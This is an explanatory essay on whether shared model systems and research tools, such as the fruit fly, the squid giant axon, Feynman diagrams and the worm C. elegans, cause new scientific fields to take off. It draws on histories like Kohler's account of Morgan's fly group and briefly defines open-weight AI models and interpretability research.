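# Shared model organisms and research tools: do they make new scientific fields take off?

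## What are shared model systems, and what counts as a takeoff?

A model system is an organism, a material or an AI model that many researchers study so that they can combine their results. Biologists have worked this way with the fruit fly, the mouse, baker's yeast and the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Researchers who study the insides of AI models now share downloadable models similarly. Several of the fields built on these species grew fast, but it is hard to tell whether sharing caused the growth, because a growing field also has more people to share things with.

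Two laboratories might study how animals inherit eye colour, one in moths and the other in beetles, each with its own food, crossing methods and names for the colours. If the moth laboratory found a new eye colour, the beetle laboratory could read about it but couldn't check the result or build on it without starting a moth colony. If both laboratories instead used the same strain of fruit fly and the same map of its genes, one could find a new eye colour and place it on the map near a gene for bent wings. The other could then send for the flies, repeat the cross within weeks, and use the new position to locate the next gene along.

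A gene is a stretch of DNA that parents pass to their offspring and that affects some trait. A mutant is an individual with a changed version of a gene, such as a fly with white eyes instead of the usual red. A strain is a line that breeders have kept apart until its members are nearly alike, so that researchers in two cities can use its flies interchangeably. The map gives the order of the genes along the chromosomes.

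A research tool is anything researchers use to produce results, such as a material, an instrument, a dataset or a program. Many model systems are also tools, but some organisms are used as tools without being models. Laboratories once used the frog *Xenopus* as a pregnancy test because it responds to human hormones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) notes that nobody considered the frogs a model of human reproduction. The fly is both a model and a tool, since geneticists study it and also use its known genes to find unknown ones.

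### Model organisms and experimental organisms

Biologists use the term "model organism" loosely, and the label is tied to funding. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, drew up an official list that grew to thirteen species, and scientists who worked on other animals soon began to propose adding theirs. In *What's so special about model organisms?*, Ankeny and Leonelli (2011) argued for a narrower meaning. They distinguish a laboratory species' representational target, the phenomena that people study through it, from its representational scope, the range of other organisms to which they expect the results to apply. If a physiologist studies breathing in frogs in order to understand mammals, breathing is the target and mammals are the scope.

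On this account, an experimental organism is a species chosen because it suits one particular question. Its target is narrow, and its scope may be anything from the species itself to all animals. A model organism has both a broad target and a broad scope. Geneticists, embryologists and physiologists all study it as a whole creature, hoping for findings that hold for many other species, including humans. It also comes with a standard strain, stock centres that keep, check and send out such strains, and shared databases, and the community expects anyone who uses these resources to contribute to them. Worm researchers meet every year as "worm people", whereas pigeon researchers, as Ankeny and Leonelli observe, go to the meetings of their disciplines.

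The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* easily meets the definition today. It is small and breeds fast, it has standard strains and a community database, and findings from it have held in other species. Ankeny and Leonelli, in *Model Organisms* (2020), give the example of the homeobox, a DNA sequence in flies that biologists found in 1983 to recur across the animal kingdom. Early researchers, however, compared the fly with its close relatives, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it came to stand in for distant species only with the molecular biology of the 1950s and after. By then it had been central to genetics for decades. If fly genetics took off before the 1950s, the fly's use as a model for distant species can't have caused the takeoff.

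The squid is a harder case. It has nerve fibres, or axons, that are visible to the naked eye and up to a thousand times as thick as most vertebrate axons. The zoologist John Zachary Young introduced them to physiologists in the mid-1930s. The historian Maxson Jones (2025) recounts that Alan Hodgkin, Andrew Huxley and Bernard Katz began inserting electrodes into the fibre in 1939. In the late 1940s, they and two researchers at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, developed the voltage clamp, a feedback circuit that holds the voltage across the fibre's membrane at a chosen value while the experimenter records the response. Such experiments led to the explanation of the nerve impulse as a movement of sodium and potassium ions, which helped to explain excitation in all nerve cells.

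The squid is an experimental organism by Ankeny and Leonelli's test. Green, Dietrich and colleagues (2018), in *'Extreme' organisms and the problem of generalization*, class it as a "Krogh organism", after the physiologist August Krogh, who held in 1929 that many problems can be studied most conveniently in some particular animal. Researchers picked the squid for one accessible trait. Krogh organisms typically have no standard strain and little infrastructure. Squid research fits this description, since fishermen off Cape Cod still catch the animals each spring, as Dinneen (2021) reports in *Untangling mysteries of the brain*.

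Yet squid work was plainly shared. Physiologists travelled to the same few marine stations, at Plymouth, Naples and Woods Hole, where they worked on the same fibre and came to use the same clamp. A history from the Marine Biological Laboratory at Woods Hole credits "networks of researchers slowly accreting data" more than single heroes. These researchers shared a preparation, an instrument and places to work, but no strain. So a model system need not be a model organism, and anyone who looked for takeoffs only on the NIH's list would miss this one. An animal used this way can also later become a model organism. Staff at Woods Hole are now trying to master rearing squid and octopuses in tanks, and Hakai Magazine's *The Newest Lab Rat Has Eight Arms* describes the aim as the next great model organism.

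Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda, in *Modeling versatility as the hallmark of model organisms*, agree that model organisms are special but dispute the reason. They argue that a whole mouse is not a model of anything. Researchers pick out parts of it and build a separate model from each, such as a model of a metabolic disease or of how a cancer develops, and one may hold for all mammals while another holds only for rodents. In their view, the mouse is special because one standardised animal can support so many models. Versatility seems a more useful idea than scope for the question of growth, because it affects how many laboratories can use the same animal, whereas scope concerns how widely a result applies.

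Ankeny and Leonelli count an organised community and shared resources among the defining features of a model organism, so the observation that model organisms have large, busy communities is partly true by definition. This makes their definition hard to use for studying what makes fields grow. A fair test has to examine each feature separately, for instance by comparing a field before and after its stock centre opened.

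### Neural networks and open weights

The AI case involves neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the result. For example, a unit that receives 2 and 3 and has weights of 0.5 and −0.2 computes (2 × 0.5) + (3 × −0.2) = 0.4. The 0.4 is an activation, a number that the network computes while it processes an input. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. After that the weights normally stay fixed, but the activations still change with the input.

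An open-weight model is a model whose learned weights anyone may download and run. Two laboratories that download the same file have identical copies, whereas no two flies are identical, and each laboratory can record the model's activations or change them. If a company offers its model only through a website, outsiders can see little beyond the input and output text. Mechanistic interpretability, or interpretability for short, is research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Much of this research looks for features, which are patterns in the activations that seem to stand for something recognisable. Researchers often look for them with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

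### What counts as a takeoff

A takeoff is a sustained rise in a field's researchers and output, driven by the field's own earlier results. This last condition excludes growth that depends only on funding. A government can double a field's papers by doubling its budget, but the number of papers may drop again if the budget is cut.

As an invented example, suppose that a field starts with 100 projects and that each finished project leads people to start *r* new ones on average. Without outside money, the field grows if *r* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. After five rounds it would have about 249 projects at *r* = 1.2 (100 × 1.2⁵), but only about 59 at *r* = 0.9. Now suppose that outside money starts 20 extra projects in every round while *r* stays at 0.9. The field grows to about 141 projects in five rounds, then levels off towards 200, where the 20 extra projects only replace the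 20 lost each round. A graph of the first few rounds would look like a takeoff, but it isn't one, because each finished project still leads to fewer than one new project on average.

A shared tool could raise *r* by making it easier to start. A student who gets a healthy strain and a tested recipe by post can begin at once, so more of the openings are taken up. A shared tool could also make results comparable. Two laboratories that disagree about the same strain can rule out a difference between their animals, which makes the disagreement a project that someone can settle. Results may also help with the next study, as each gene on the map makes its neighbours easier to place. This last effect is probably the most important for a takeoff, because it grows with the number of results already in, while a ready-made strain saves the hundredth user no more work than the tenth.

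Researchers have estimated something like *r* for one tool, Feynman diagrams, which are line drawings that physicists use to organise long calculations about particles. In *The power of a good idea*, Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues went through physics journals page by page to count the authors who used the diagrams in the United States and Japan from 1949 to 1954 and in the Soviet Union from 1952 to 1959. They fitted epidemic equations to these counts. The central quantity is *R*₀, the number of new users that one user brings in over their whole time using the tool, while nearly everyone else is still open to it. The tool spreads if *R*₀ is above 1. In the simplest version, *R*₀ = β/(γ + μ), where β is the yearly rate at which a user wins over others and γ + μ is the rate at which users stop using the tool.

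That version gave averages of about 7 for the United States, 17 for Japan and 6 for the Soviet Union. A fuller version that included apprenticeship and sceptics gave 15, 65 and 25, so the exact values are unreliable, though Japan had the highest average in every version. The figures were high mainly because people kept using the diagrams for a long time, and much less because they were persuaded quickly. *R*₀ is a number of people over a career and *r* is a number of projects in a round, but the threshold at 1 works the same way.

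A field's takeoff has to be measured against the growth of science as a whole. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, studied nearly 1.5 million papers in an online repository whose yearly total doubles about every six years. A field that doubled its papers in six years had only kept pace, so they measured each field's share of the total. Of the 72 fields they analysed, 66 followed a curve with a steep rise and a slower decline. They had left out fields with several peaks and fields whose peak lay too near either end of the record, so the result does not mean that every field must decline. They also found that papers cite more earlier work as a field ages, as would be expected if the field builds on its own results, although later papers also have more to cite.

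A field's researchers and its papers need to be counted separately. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues found in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* that some fields produce more new papers per new author as they grow, while others produce fewer.

A change in co-authorship patterns is another sign of a takeoff. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, traced co-authorship in nine fields and found in each a point at which scattered groups joined into one cluster that came to include nearly all the authors. String theory reached this point at about 900 authors and sustainability science at about 6,300. They interpreted this as a sign that people had come to share questions, concepts and methods. In most fields, the number of links between authors also grew faster than the number of authors.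 In nanotechnology, doubling the number of authors multiplied the links by about 2.6. The exception in their earlier work was cold fusion, where links grew only in proportion to authors. *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, a 2018 study of more than 189,000 articles, found the same merging across many fields. Co-authorship is an imperfect measure for shared tools, though, because two laboratories that order the same strain from a stock centre can build on each other's results for years without writing a paper together.

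### Trigger, amplifier or by-product

People who say that a tool "made" a field may mean different things. The tool may be a trigger, meaning that the takeoff would not have happened without it, or would have happened much later. It may be an amplifier, which increases growth that has other causes. Or it may be a by-product, which results from growth and adds nothing to it, as when a field gets a stock centre because it has enough people who want one.

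In the invented field above, a trigger would raise *r* from 0.9 to 1.2. An amplifier might raise it from 1.1 to 1.2, which would increase the number of projects after five rounds from 161 to 249. In the field that depends on outside money, an amplifier might raise *r* from 0.9 to 0.95, which would raise the ceiling from 200 projects to 400 without causing a takeoff. A by-product would leave *r* unchanged.

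The best evidence that a tool was a trigger would be a field that had money and people but did not grow for years, grew soon after the tool arrived, and still did not grow wherever the tool was missing. If the tool was an amplifier, growth should already be under way and speed up where access improves, while similar fields without the tool grow more slowly. If growth came first, and better access made no difference to later work, the tool was a by-product. A tool that arrived after growth began did not trigger it, but an earlier arrival is not enough to show that it did.

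Funding makes it hard to tell whether shared organisms and tools cause a field to grow. An internal NIH study found that projects on model organisms won grants at a higher rate than NIH applications in general, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that increases in federal funding for particular organisms coincided with increases in publications. The grants may have produced the papers, or a productive community may have attracted the grants. Some of the same money also paid for stock centres and databases. Ankeny and Leonelli call the organism and its community "co-constitutive", meaning that each helped to make the other. That is probably right as history, but it leaves open what started the growth, since a tool can speed up growth that it did not start.

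The spread of Feynman diagrams allows a rough comparison of the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan. In the United States, the number of physics graduate students doubled about every six years after the war, and federal funding for physics grew more than tenfold. The Soviet Union expanded its physics on a similar scale, but the Cold War cut off informal contact with American physicists just before the diagrams appeared, and the influential theorist Lev Landau kept them out of his seminar. Soviet physicists adopted the diagrams late and matched the American and Japanese pace only after long visits became possible in 1955. Japan was short of funds and supplies, yet the diagrams spread fastest there, helped by a new physicists' newsletter and a tenfold expansion of the universities.

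Across all three countries, Bettencourt and colleagues know of only one case in which physicists learned the method from print alone. Money and manpower did not spread the tool without personal contact. But the counts measure how many people used the diagrams, not the size of particle physics, so they can't settle whether the diagrams made the field grow faster.

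## How did the fruit fly carry one laboratory's methods around the world?

To spread fly genetics, researchers had to mail living flies of known ancestry as well as train people, whereas Feynman diagrams required little beyond teaching, pencil and paper. The field began around 1910 in the laboratory of Thomas Hunt Morgan, a zoologist at Columbia University. To explain how its methods reached other laboratories, the historian Robert Kohler argued in *Lords of the Fly* (1994), and again in *Moral Economy, Material Culture, and Community in Drosophila Genetics* (1999), that the map of the fly's genes, the standard strain and the custom of giving strains away developed together and made one another possible.

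### From student projects to mutants

Kohler rejects the usual story that Morgan chose the fly because it suits genetics, with a life cycle as short as ten days and up to a thousand offspring. Biologists first kept flies mainly for student projects, because orchards were full of them in autumn, they stayed active through the winter, and a student who killed a culture could replace it for almost nothing. A review titled *Drosophila melanogaster* traces the fly's use in research from the entomologist Charles Woodworth at Harvard, through William Castle and Frank Lutz, to Morgan, who wanted animals cheaper than mice and had very little room. Carlson (1974), in *The Drosophila Group*, found it unclear whether Castle or Lutz had urged Morgan to try flies. Fernandus Payne remembered catching Morgan's first flies in about 1907 with a jar of cut fruit on a window ledge.

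Morgan was testing the Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries's idea that species go through "mutating periods" in which large changes suddenly appear. He wasn't looking for genes. For about two years he found nothing of interest. Then, in January 1910, he noticed flies with a dark trident pattern on the thorax. White eyes followed in early May, miniature wings in August and vermilion eyes in November.

Kohler explains the timing by the size of the experiments. Visible mutations appear in perhaps a few flies per hundred thousand, so a student project with a few hundred flies would almost never produce one. Some of Morgan's breeding experiments used more than a hundred thousand flies. Morgan and Bridges (1916) gave the same explanation in *Sex-linked Inheritance in Drosophila*, although they thought this species probably also mutates more often than some of its relatives.

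Castle's laboratory at Harvard probably bred enough flies to produce mutants, but Castle wanted to know only whether inbreeding lowered fertility. To save time he counted pupae instead of inspecting large numbers of adults, so he had little chance of seeing an odd eye colour. The fly had been in laboratories for about a decade by then without starting a new field, so it is hard to call the animal alone the trigger. It became productive only when researchers bred enough flies and examined the adults.

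### Gene mapping and the "breeder reactor"

Genes sit on chromosomes, thread-like bodies in the cell, and a fly inherits one set from each parent. When a female makes eggs, the two partners in a pair of chromosomes sometimes swap matching pieces. If one partner carries the mutant versions of genes A and B and the other carries the normal versions, most of her offspring inherit both mutant versions or neither. But when a swap falls between A and B, an offspring can inherit one mutant version without the other. Geneticists call such an offspring a recombinant. Swaps fall between distant genes more often than between close ones, so the share of recombinants among the offspring indicates how far apart the two genes are.

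If 30 of 1,000 offspring, or 3 per cent, are recombinants, A and B lie 3 map units apart. A second laboratory that finds a new mutant, C, can place it on the same map. It sends for flies that carry A, crosses them with its C flies and counts 50 recombinants in 1,000, so C lies 5 units from A. C could be 2 units beyond B, or on the other side of A and 8 units from B. A cross between C and B shows which, as it should produce about 20 recombinants in 1,000 in the first case and about 80 in the second. The second laboratory doesn't have to measure the distance from A to B again, as long as its flies behave like the first laboratory's.

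Alfred Sturtevant, a nineteen-year-old undergraduate, drew the first map from Morgan's data in the winter of 1911. Kohler dates the systematic mapping project, which Sturtevant began with another student, Calvin Bridges, to 5 May 1912. The genes for yellow body and white eyes were so close together that swaps separated them only about once in a hundred times. White eyes was about 35 units from miniature wings and about 50 from a wing mutant called rudimentary. Morgan at first saw no connection between white eyes and rudimentary, because at that distance recombinants are about as common as other offspring.

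Long distances are also harder to measure, because a chromosome can swap segments twice between two far-apart genes. The second swap puts the two genes back together, so anyone counting offspring misses both swaps. Geneticists get a better figure by adding up short distances, so each gene placed in a gap improves the map around it.

Mapping also produced new mutants to map. Kohler compares it to a breeder reactor, a nuclear reactor that makes more fuel than it burns. Geneticists needed large crosses because small ones gave rough distances. With 1,000 offspring and a true distance of 3 units, chance alone will usually put the measured distance between about 2 and 4. With 10,000 offspring, the range narrows to about 2.7 to 3.3. Anyone who inspects that many flies is likely to find new mutants eventually, and mapping each one takes more large crosses.

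Such a chain grows only if geneticists count enough flies. If visible mutants appear three times in 100,000 flies and it takes 50,000 flies to place one mutant precisely, the work yields 1.5 new mutants on average and the chain grows. If geneticists settle for less precision and count 20,000 flies, it yields 0.6 and the chain dies out. These figures are illustrative, and in practice one cross could serve several genes, but they show how a demand for precision could push *r*, the number of new projects that each finished project starts, above 1.

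Before 1912, Morgan's group sorted mutants by organ, with one list for eyes and another for bristles, and wrote each mutant as a formula of factors present or absent. A new eye colour could force them to rewrite the formulas for all the others, whereas adding a new gene to a genetic map left the old ones roughly where they were.

Kohler's best evidence for the flood of mutants is a letter in which Morgan asked "who could have foreseen such a deluge", but Morgan wrote it in March 1911, more than a year before the mapping project began. Evidently, large breeding experiments of any kind could produce such a flood. Mapping probably added a reason to keep breeding on that scale and a way to use every mutant that turned up.

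### Rebuilding the fly

A shared map was useless if flies in different laboratories gave different distances between genes, and at first they often did. Wild flies carry hidden genes that kill some of the offspring or change the effects of other genes. Even within a species, results varied with the region the flies came from, the food they were raised on and the temperature they were kept at.

Morgan and Bridges described a mutant fly with an abnormal abdomen. In moist bottles with plenty of fresh food, the dark bands on the abdomen became faint or disappeared. As the bottles dried out, flies with the same gene began to hatch looking normal. A laboratory that kept its bottles dry would have counted many mutants as normal flies and mapped the gene to the wrong place.

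The group first tried correction factors, which did not work. Using one food, one kind of bottle and one crossing procedure removed much of the variation. To reduce the rest, they altered the flies themselves. Over about a decade, Bridges and his colleagues took chromosomes from many strains, removed the troublesome genes and combined what was left into flies that gave clean results. Without this work, as Kohler points out, critics could have said that mapping worked only at Columbia.

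Mendel's theory of inheritance also passed tests that the group could not have rigged by breeding flies to give "clean" results, meaning results that fitted the theory. By 1916 the group had studied more than a hundred inherited characters. These fell into four sets, matching the four pairs of chromosomes visible under the microscope, and the characters within each set tended to be inherited together. Bridges also inferred from the unexpected appearance of some females' offspring that the mothers had an extra Y chromosome, and examination of the mothers' cells confirmed it.

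### The customs of the fly room

Kohler calls the group's unwritten rules a "moral economy". He took the phrase from the historian E. P. Thompson, who used it for the ideas of fairness behind food riots in eighteenth-century England. In a laboratory, such rules determine who may use the tools, who gets the credit and who decides what to work on.

Everyone in Morgan's group could use all the fly stocks, and nobody could reserve a line of research. Credit went to whoever first made an idea work in an experiment, even if someone else had thought of it. People picked up ideas from the constant talk in the lab and did not have to acknowledge them in print. Morgan controlled the grant money, but he left the daily research largely to Sturtevant and Bridges, who also looked after most of the students and visitors.

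The group extended these customs to outsiders. Before 1912, it began sending free flies to any qualified researcher who asked, including mutants it had not yet published. Kohler reconstructed three rules from the letters sent with the flies.

- Reciprocity meant that anyone who received stocks had to send some if asked. The large centres gave far more than they got, but they generally refused money from researchers. Only teachers who wanted flies for classes gradually came to pay, since they had nothing to send back.
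- Disclosure meant that recipients told the donor which experiments they planned. A donor could then warn them about overlapping work, and a recipient who poached a problem could not plead ignorance.
- Limited ownership meant that a person could claim a problem for a while but that tools belonged to the whole community. For specially built stocks, users were expected to ask the maker's permission, and the maker was expected to give it.

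The third rule caused some friction. When the Swedish geneticist Gert Bonnier used one of Bridges's special stocks without asking, fly workers wondered whether they could trust him with more. He had not known the etiquette. Curt Stern asked the group to leave him a problem that he and they had both begun to study. Sturtevant replied sharply that nobody had copyright on a problem, and Stern dropped the matter. Kohler knows of no case of serious abuse.

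He argues that exchanging stocks and know-how did more than publication could, since papers "spread the word" of mapping while exchange "spread the work". A geneticist who read about gene C knew where it was, but one who also had the flies could use C to find the next gene. The letters that came with the flies also carried news of results and plans well before they reached print. People who had made the method work themselves were also more likely to trust it. Until 1921, William Bateson, the English biologist who named genetics, attacked the theory that genes sit on chromosomes. According to Carlson, he reluctantly conceded that the theory had some merit after visiting Morgan's laboratory.

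The generosity also served the group's interests. In 1911 and 1912, when Morgan could not keep up with his mutants, he offered teachers at small colleges a PhD in return for doing some of the work. He supplied the flies and instructions, and they did the crosses in their own time. Later recruits could join knowing they would keep access to the stocks after they left. *Living collections* (Bangham, 2019) describes a less friendly side of the arrangement, in which a few powerful people used exchange to divide up the mapping work and keep track of who was working on what.

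### A newsletter and its directories

Private letters worked less well as the field grew and scattered. In 1934 Bridges and Milislav Demerec, a geneticist at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, started the *Drosophila Information Service*, a newsletter that came out about once a year. It printed technical tips, short research notes, lists of each laboratory's stocks and a directory of fly workers. Reciprocity had been a custom, but now a laboratory could receive the newsletter only if it allowed its stock list to be printed there.

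The directories give a rough measure of the field's size. Dietrich and Tambasco (2007), in *Beyond the Boss and the Boys*, counted the people that American laboratories listed. Their totals rose from 67 in 1934 to 118 in 1937, fell to 91 by 1940 and 78 at the end of the war, then rose to 140 in 1949, 348 in 1960 and 631 in 1970.

From 1945 to 1970 the number of fly workers doubled about every eight years, while the number of American physics students doubled about every six years after the war. The free exchange of flies was well established in the 1930s, yet the number of fly workers fell by almost a quarter between 1937 and 1940, before the United States entered the war. It didn't return to its 1937 level until 1948, when American science in general was expanding. So exchange was not enough by itself to keep the field growing. But we can't tell from the directories how exchange affected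 the field's first takeoff, because they begin 24 years after the first mutants.

### What it took to keep the stocks

Nobody has found a reliable way to freeze and revive flies, so someone has to move every stock to fresh food every couple of weeks for as long as anyone may want it. Morgan's group moved to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1928, and in the 1930s the laboratory there kept nearly 600 stocks under a full-time curator. It received the first federal grant specifically for fly stocks in 1958. By then fly genetics was almost fifty years old, so publicly funded stock centres cannot have triggered its takeoff. They maintained and expanded an exchange that laboratories had previously run themselves.

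In the 1990s three of the handful of such centres ran into trouble for different reasons, Bangham recounts. The Mid-America centre in Bowling Green, Ohio, looked after its flies very well. But a panel of geneticists found too many old stocks that researchers no longer wanted, and gene names that did not match those in FlyBase, the field's new shared database. The centre lost its federal funding and closed in 1997. The National Drosophila Species Stock Center kept some 1,500 stocks from about 300 species, and many of these needed special food. Users complained that it had sent them the wrong flies. It survived by moving to Tucson, Arizona, under new managers.

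The European centre at Umeå in Sweden closed in 2000 because of money problems. It relied partly on voluntary payments from national research councils. Some councils never paid, including Germany's, although German fly laboratories were thriving and supported the centre. The European Commission then stopped paying the running costs of such facilities. Umeå tried to charge laboratories for each stock, but bank fees and paperwork in so many currencies made this unworkable. Most of its flies went to a new centre in Kyoto.

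Many of the Mid-America stocks went to Bloomington, Indiana, where the collection has grown from about 7,000 stocks in the late 1980s to more than 70,000. About 55 mostly part-time stock keepers look after them. Since the late 1990s the centre has charged a small fee per stock because its federal funders required it. A stock needs about six orders a year to cover its costs, and the managers regularly discard stocks that few people order. The closures are a poor test of whether the field needed its stock centres, since researchers could still order most of the flies from other centres.

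### How well Kohler's account holds up

Kohler attributes the group's generosity mainly to the fly, which gave geneticists more research problems than they could work on, so they lost little by giving one away. Morgan had given a similar explanation in 1917, when he wrote that he could perhaps claim no special virtue because "Drosophila is like the air we breathe".

Flies were plentiful, but keeping them took labour, and much of it fell to people whom the standard histories leave out. Dietrich and Tambasco object to the picture of Morgan as the "boss" and his students as "the boys", a phrase that Kohler also uses. In the 1970 directory, 232 men and 37 women held faculty posts, while 46 men and 170 women were technical assistants, the category that included stock keepers. Aloha Hannah Alava, who worked in a fly laboratory at Berkeley in the 1940s, called stock keeping a "tedious, tiresome,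 and thankless job" that men there avoided. Sharing flies was easy partly because low-ranking staff maintained the stocks.

Besides abundance, the group had a grant from the Carnegie Institution, which kept Morgan, Sturtevant and Bridges together for decades. Kohler notes that no group of comparable size and talent challenged them for almost twenty-five years. Without such rivals, they risked little by sharing. The exchange of flies continued after rival groups appeared in the 1930s, which suggests that the lack of competition was not essential. But by then recipients of the newsletter were starting to have to provide stock lists, so the customs no longer depended on trust alone.

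The clearest support for Kohler comes from George Beadle, a fly geneticist who took up research on vitamins and was disgusted to find secrecy and racing. Only one laboratory can be first to find a particular vitamin, whereas a fly geneticist who was beaten to one gene could turn to the next. Beadle brought his old habits with him, so the difference probably lay more in how each field rewarded its winners than in the people it attracted. Kohler sees the same pattern in the hunt for the AIDS virus, and he links the later decline of open exchange in molecular biology to patents and the money in biotechnology. He also cautions that abundance alone does not make people share. Morgan's group came from a generation of American biologists who already prized mutual aid, especially at summer stations such as Woods Hole.

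Other historians doubt that the group was so harmonious. Carlson, writing twenty years before Kohler's book, complained that accounts of it were "idyllic" and came largely from Sturtevant. Hermann Muller, another of Morgan's students, formed an anti-Morgan camp with Edgar Altenburg and Alexander Weinstein. Muller came up with ideas quickly but experimented slowly, and he came to believe that Morgan had invented the rule of giving credit only for finished experiments in order to deny him recognition he deserved. The dispute is hard to judge from the surviving papers. Morgan emptied his files every five years and destroyed Bridges's personal papers, and Sturtevant gave an archive only a careful selection of his own. Muller kept everything, including some 30,000 letters. Kohler reports Muller's grievance, but the rule favoured steady workers such as Bridges and Sturtevant, and their version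 of events became the standard one.

Another objection is that Kohler gives tools and customs too much credit and ideas too little. Carlson calls the theory of the gene the key to the group's success. An unsigned blog post, *Review of "Lords of the Fly" by Robert E. Kohler* (2008), argues that Theodosius Dobzhansky's project of tracing the ancestry of wild fly populations grew as much from a theoretical insight about inverted pieces of chromosome as from its materials. The early maps fit this objection fairly well. Sturtevant drew the first one from data that Morgan already had and added the idea that recombinants could be used to measure distance.

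Fly researchers still credit the sharing. *Taking Stock of the Drosophila Research Ecosystem* traces a "fly worker ethos" of open exchange back to Morgan's group, and Dearden (2025), in *Why just fly?*, calls the community's ethos a key driver of its success. But these researchers belong to a field that did well, and historians have also paid it unusual attention. The organisers of a conference on mutation, reported in *Imagining Mutants*, thought traditional histories of genetics were "overly focused" on the fly. Kohler returned to his book nearly three decades after it appeared, in a short essay called *Lords of the Fly Revisited* (2022).

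The growth seems to have begun before the sharing. When Morgan began to farm out crosses to college teachers in 1911, he already had more mutants than his laboratory could handle. Sharing gave the surplus to people who could use it, and they produced mutants and map positions of their own. Sharing would therefore have increased growth that was already under way, perhaps greatly. The size of the effect is uncertain because no group with a similar number of mutants kept them to itself. Later communities, including the one around the worm *C. elegans*, adopted similar customs.

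## What did worm and yeast researchers share?

Morgan's group took up a fly that was already common in student projects, then spent about a decade rebuilding it. The biologist Sydney Brenner instead began by listing what he needed in an animal, then looked for one that fitted and chose the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*.

In June 1963, Brenner wrote to Max Perutz, who headed the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England. In the letter, which Hobert Lab's *Worm History* reproduces, he predicted that molecular biologists would solve nearly all their classical problems within ten years. He wanted to move on to how animals develop and how nervous systems work, but nobody knew how to break these processes into single steps. Biologists had done this for heredity partly by studying phages, viruses that infect bacteria and are simple enough to analyse completely. Brenner wanted an animal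 he could study in the same way.

Brenner's June letter does not mention worms. By October he wanted an organism with a short life cycle, a small body and few cells that was easy to feed and suitable for genetics. His candidate was *Caenorhabditis briggsae*, a worm about a millimetre long with roughly a thousand cells, and he planned to begin by identifying every cell and tracing its ancestry. He later switched to its relative *C. elegans* because it grew better in his laboratory, according to Corsi, Wightman and Chalfie's *A Transparent Window into Biology* (2015).

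### Self-fertilising worms

Most *C. elegans* are hermaphrodites, which make both sperm and eggs and fertilise themselves. Brenner soaked worms in a chemical that causes mutations and searched their descendants for odd ones. Some mutations have a visible effect only in worms with two damaged copies of a gene. When a worm with one damaged and one normal copy fertilises itself, a quarter of its offspring get two damaged copies and show the effect. A fly geneticist would have to arrange a cross between relatives to get the same result.

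Self-fertilisation also makes a strain genetically uniform. If a worm has two different versions of some genes, the share of those genes that still differ in its descendants halves, on average, with each generation. After ten generations, or about a month, it is below one in a thousand. Worms that can't mate can still have offspring, so Brenner could keep mutants with badly damaged nerves. Corsi and colleagues list only 11 of the 302 nerve cells as essential for a hermaphrodite to grow into a fertile adult.

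Brenner's 1974 paper, *The Genetics of Caenorhabditis elegans*, described some 300 mutants and mapped about a hundred genes to six groups, one for each chromosome. A newcomer could start from this map and a few of Brenner's strains. Laboratories can also freeze worms and revive them more than forty years later, which nobody can reliably do with flies.

### Descriptions of a whole animal

Brenner's colleagues then described the worm more completely than anyone had described an animal before. John Sulston and others watched cells divide inside living, transparent worms and drew each division from the fertilised egg to the adult. They finished this family tree of cells, called the cell lineage, in 1983. A hermaphrodite forms 1,090 somatic cells (all cells except sperm, eggs and the cells that give rise to them), of which 131 die and 959 remain. The pattern is almost the same in every worm, so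 other laboratories could use the published lineage without repeating the work.

To map the nervous system, John White and three colleagues, including Brenner, cut worms into very thin slices and photographed them through an electron microscope. They traced nerve fibres from slice to slice, largely by hand, through about 8,000 prints. Their wiring diagram, published in 1986, covers all 302 nerve cells and some 8,000 connections. It combines data from several worms, so it does not exactly match the nervous system of any one animal.

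The physical map was a set of DNA fragments in their order along the worm's chromosomes. Sulston and his colleagues grew the fragments in bacteria and worked out their order by finding which ones overlapped. A geneticist who knew that a mutation lay between two mapped genes could request the fragments covering that stretch and test which one contained the gene. The map then guided the sequencing of the worm's genome, which in 1998 became the first animal genome to be completed.

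Even this standard worm has small inconsistencies. Davis, Zarowiecki and colleagues report in *WormBase in 2022* (2022) that the reference sequence came from several separately kept lines of the common strain, N2, and that no single stock matches it exactly. Researchers have since sequenced one widely available descendant of N2 and found at least 53 additional genes.

### From the lineage to the cell-death genes

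Biologists already knew that some cells die on schedule as an animal develops, for example when a tadpole loses its tail, but they didn't know which genes control these deaths. In most animals, a researcher who found a cell missing couldn't easily tell whether it had died or had never formed. The worm's lineage gave the time and place of each of the 131 deaths, so researchers could spot a mutant in which one of these cells survived.

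*From nematode to Nobel* (Ambros, Chalfie and colleagues, 2025) describes the search that followed. Normally a neighbouring cell swallows a dying cell and the corpse soon disappears. Edward Hedgecock found mutants of two genes, *ced-1* and *ced-2*, in which the corpses stayed visible. Hilary Ellis and Robert Horvitz caused new mutations in *ced-1* worms and looked for descendants without corpses. They reasoned that in some of these worms the cells might not have died. They could check this against the lineage, because a cell that had escaped death would be alive at a known position.

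This search and related ones led to the main genes. The doomed cells die only if both *ced-3* and *ced-4* work, and *ced-9* is needed to keep alive the cells that should survive. In 1993 Horvitz's group showed that *ced-3* carries the instructions for an enzyme that cuts other proteins. *ced-9* resembles BCL2, a human gene that can cause a blood cancer when overactive because it keeps unwanted cells alive. The drug venetoclax, which blocks proteins of the BCL2 family, now treats some blood cancers.

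The lineage clearly made this work easier, but the first steps are little evidence of sharing among strangers, because Horvitz had worked on the lineage with Sulston in Cambridge. Victor Ambros and Gary Ruvkun, who made another famous use of the lineage, had both trained with Horvitz. They studied mutants whose cells repeat or skip juvenile stages, errors that the lineage made easy to recognise. In 1993 this led them to the first microRNA, a tiny RNA molecule that turns down a gene. So people still carried the skills with them, as they had with Feynman diagrams. The descriptions eventually reached far beyond this circle. *Visualization of scientific production in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Berk, Özdemir and Pektaş, 2024) lists nearly 3,000 citations for the 1983 lineage paper and more than 3,600 for the wiring diagram.

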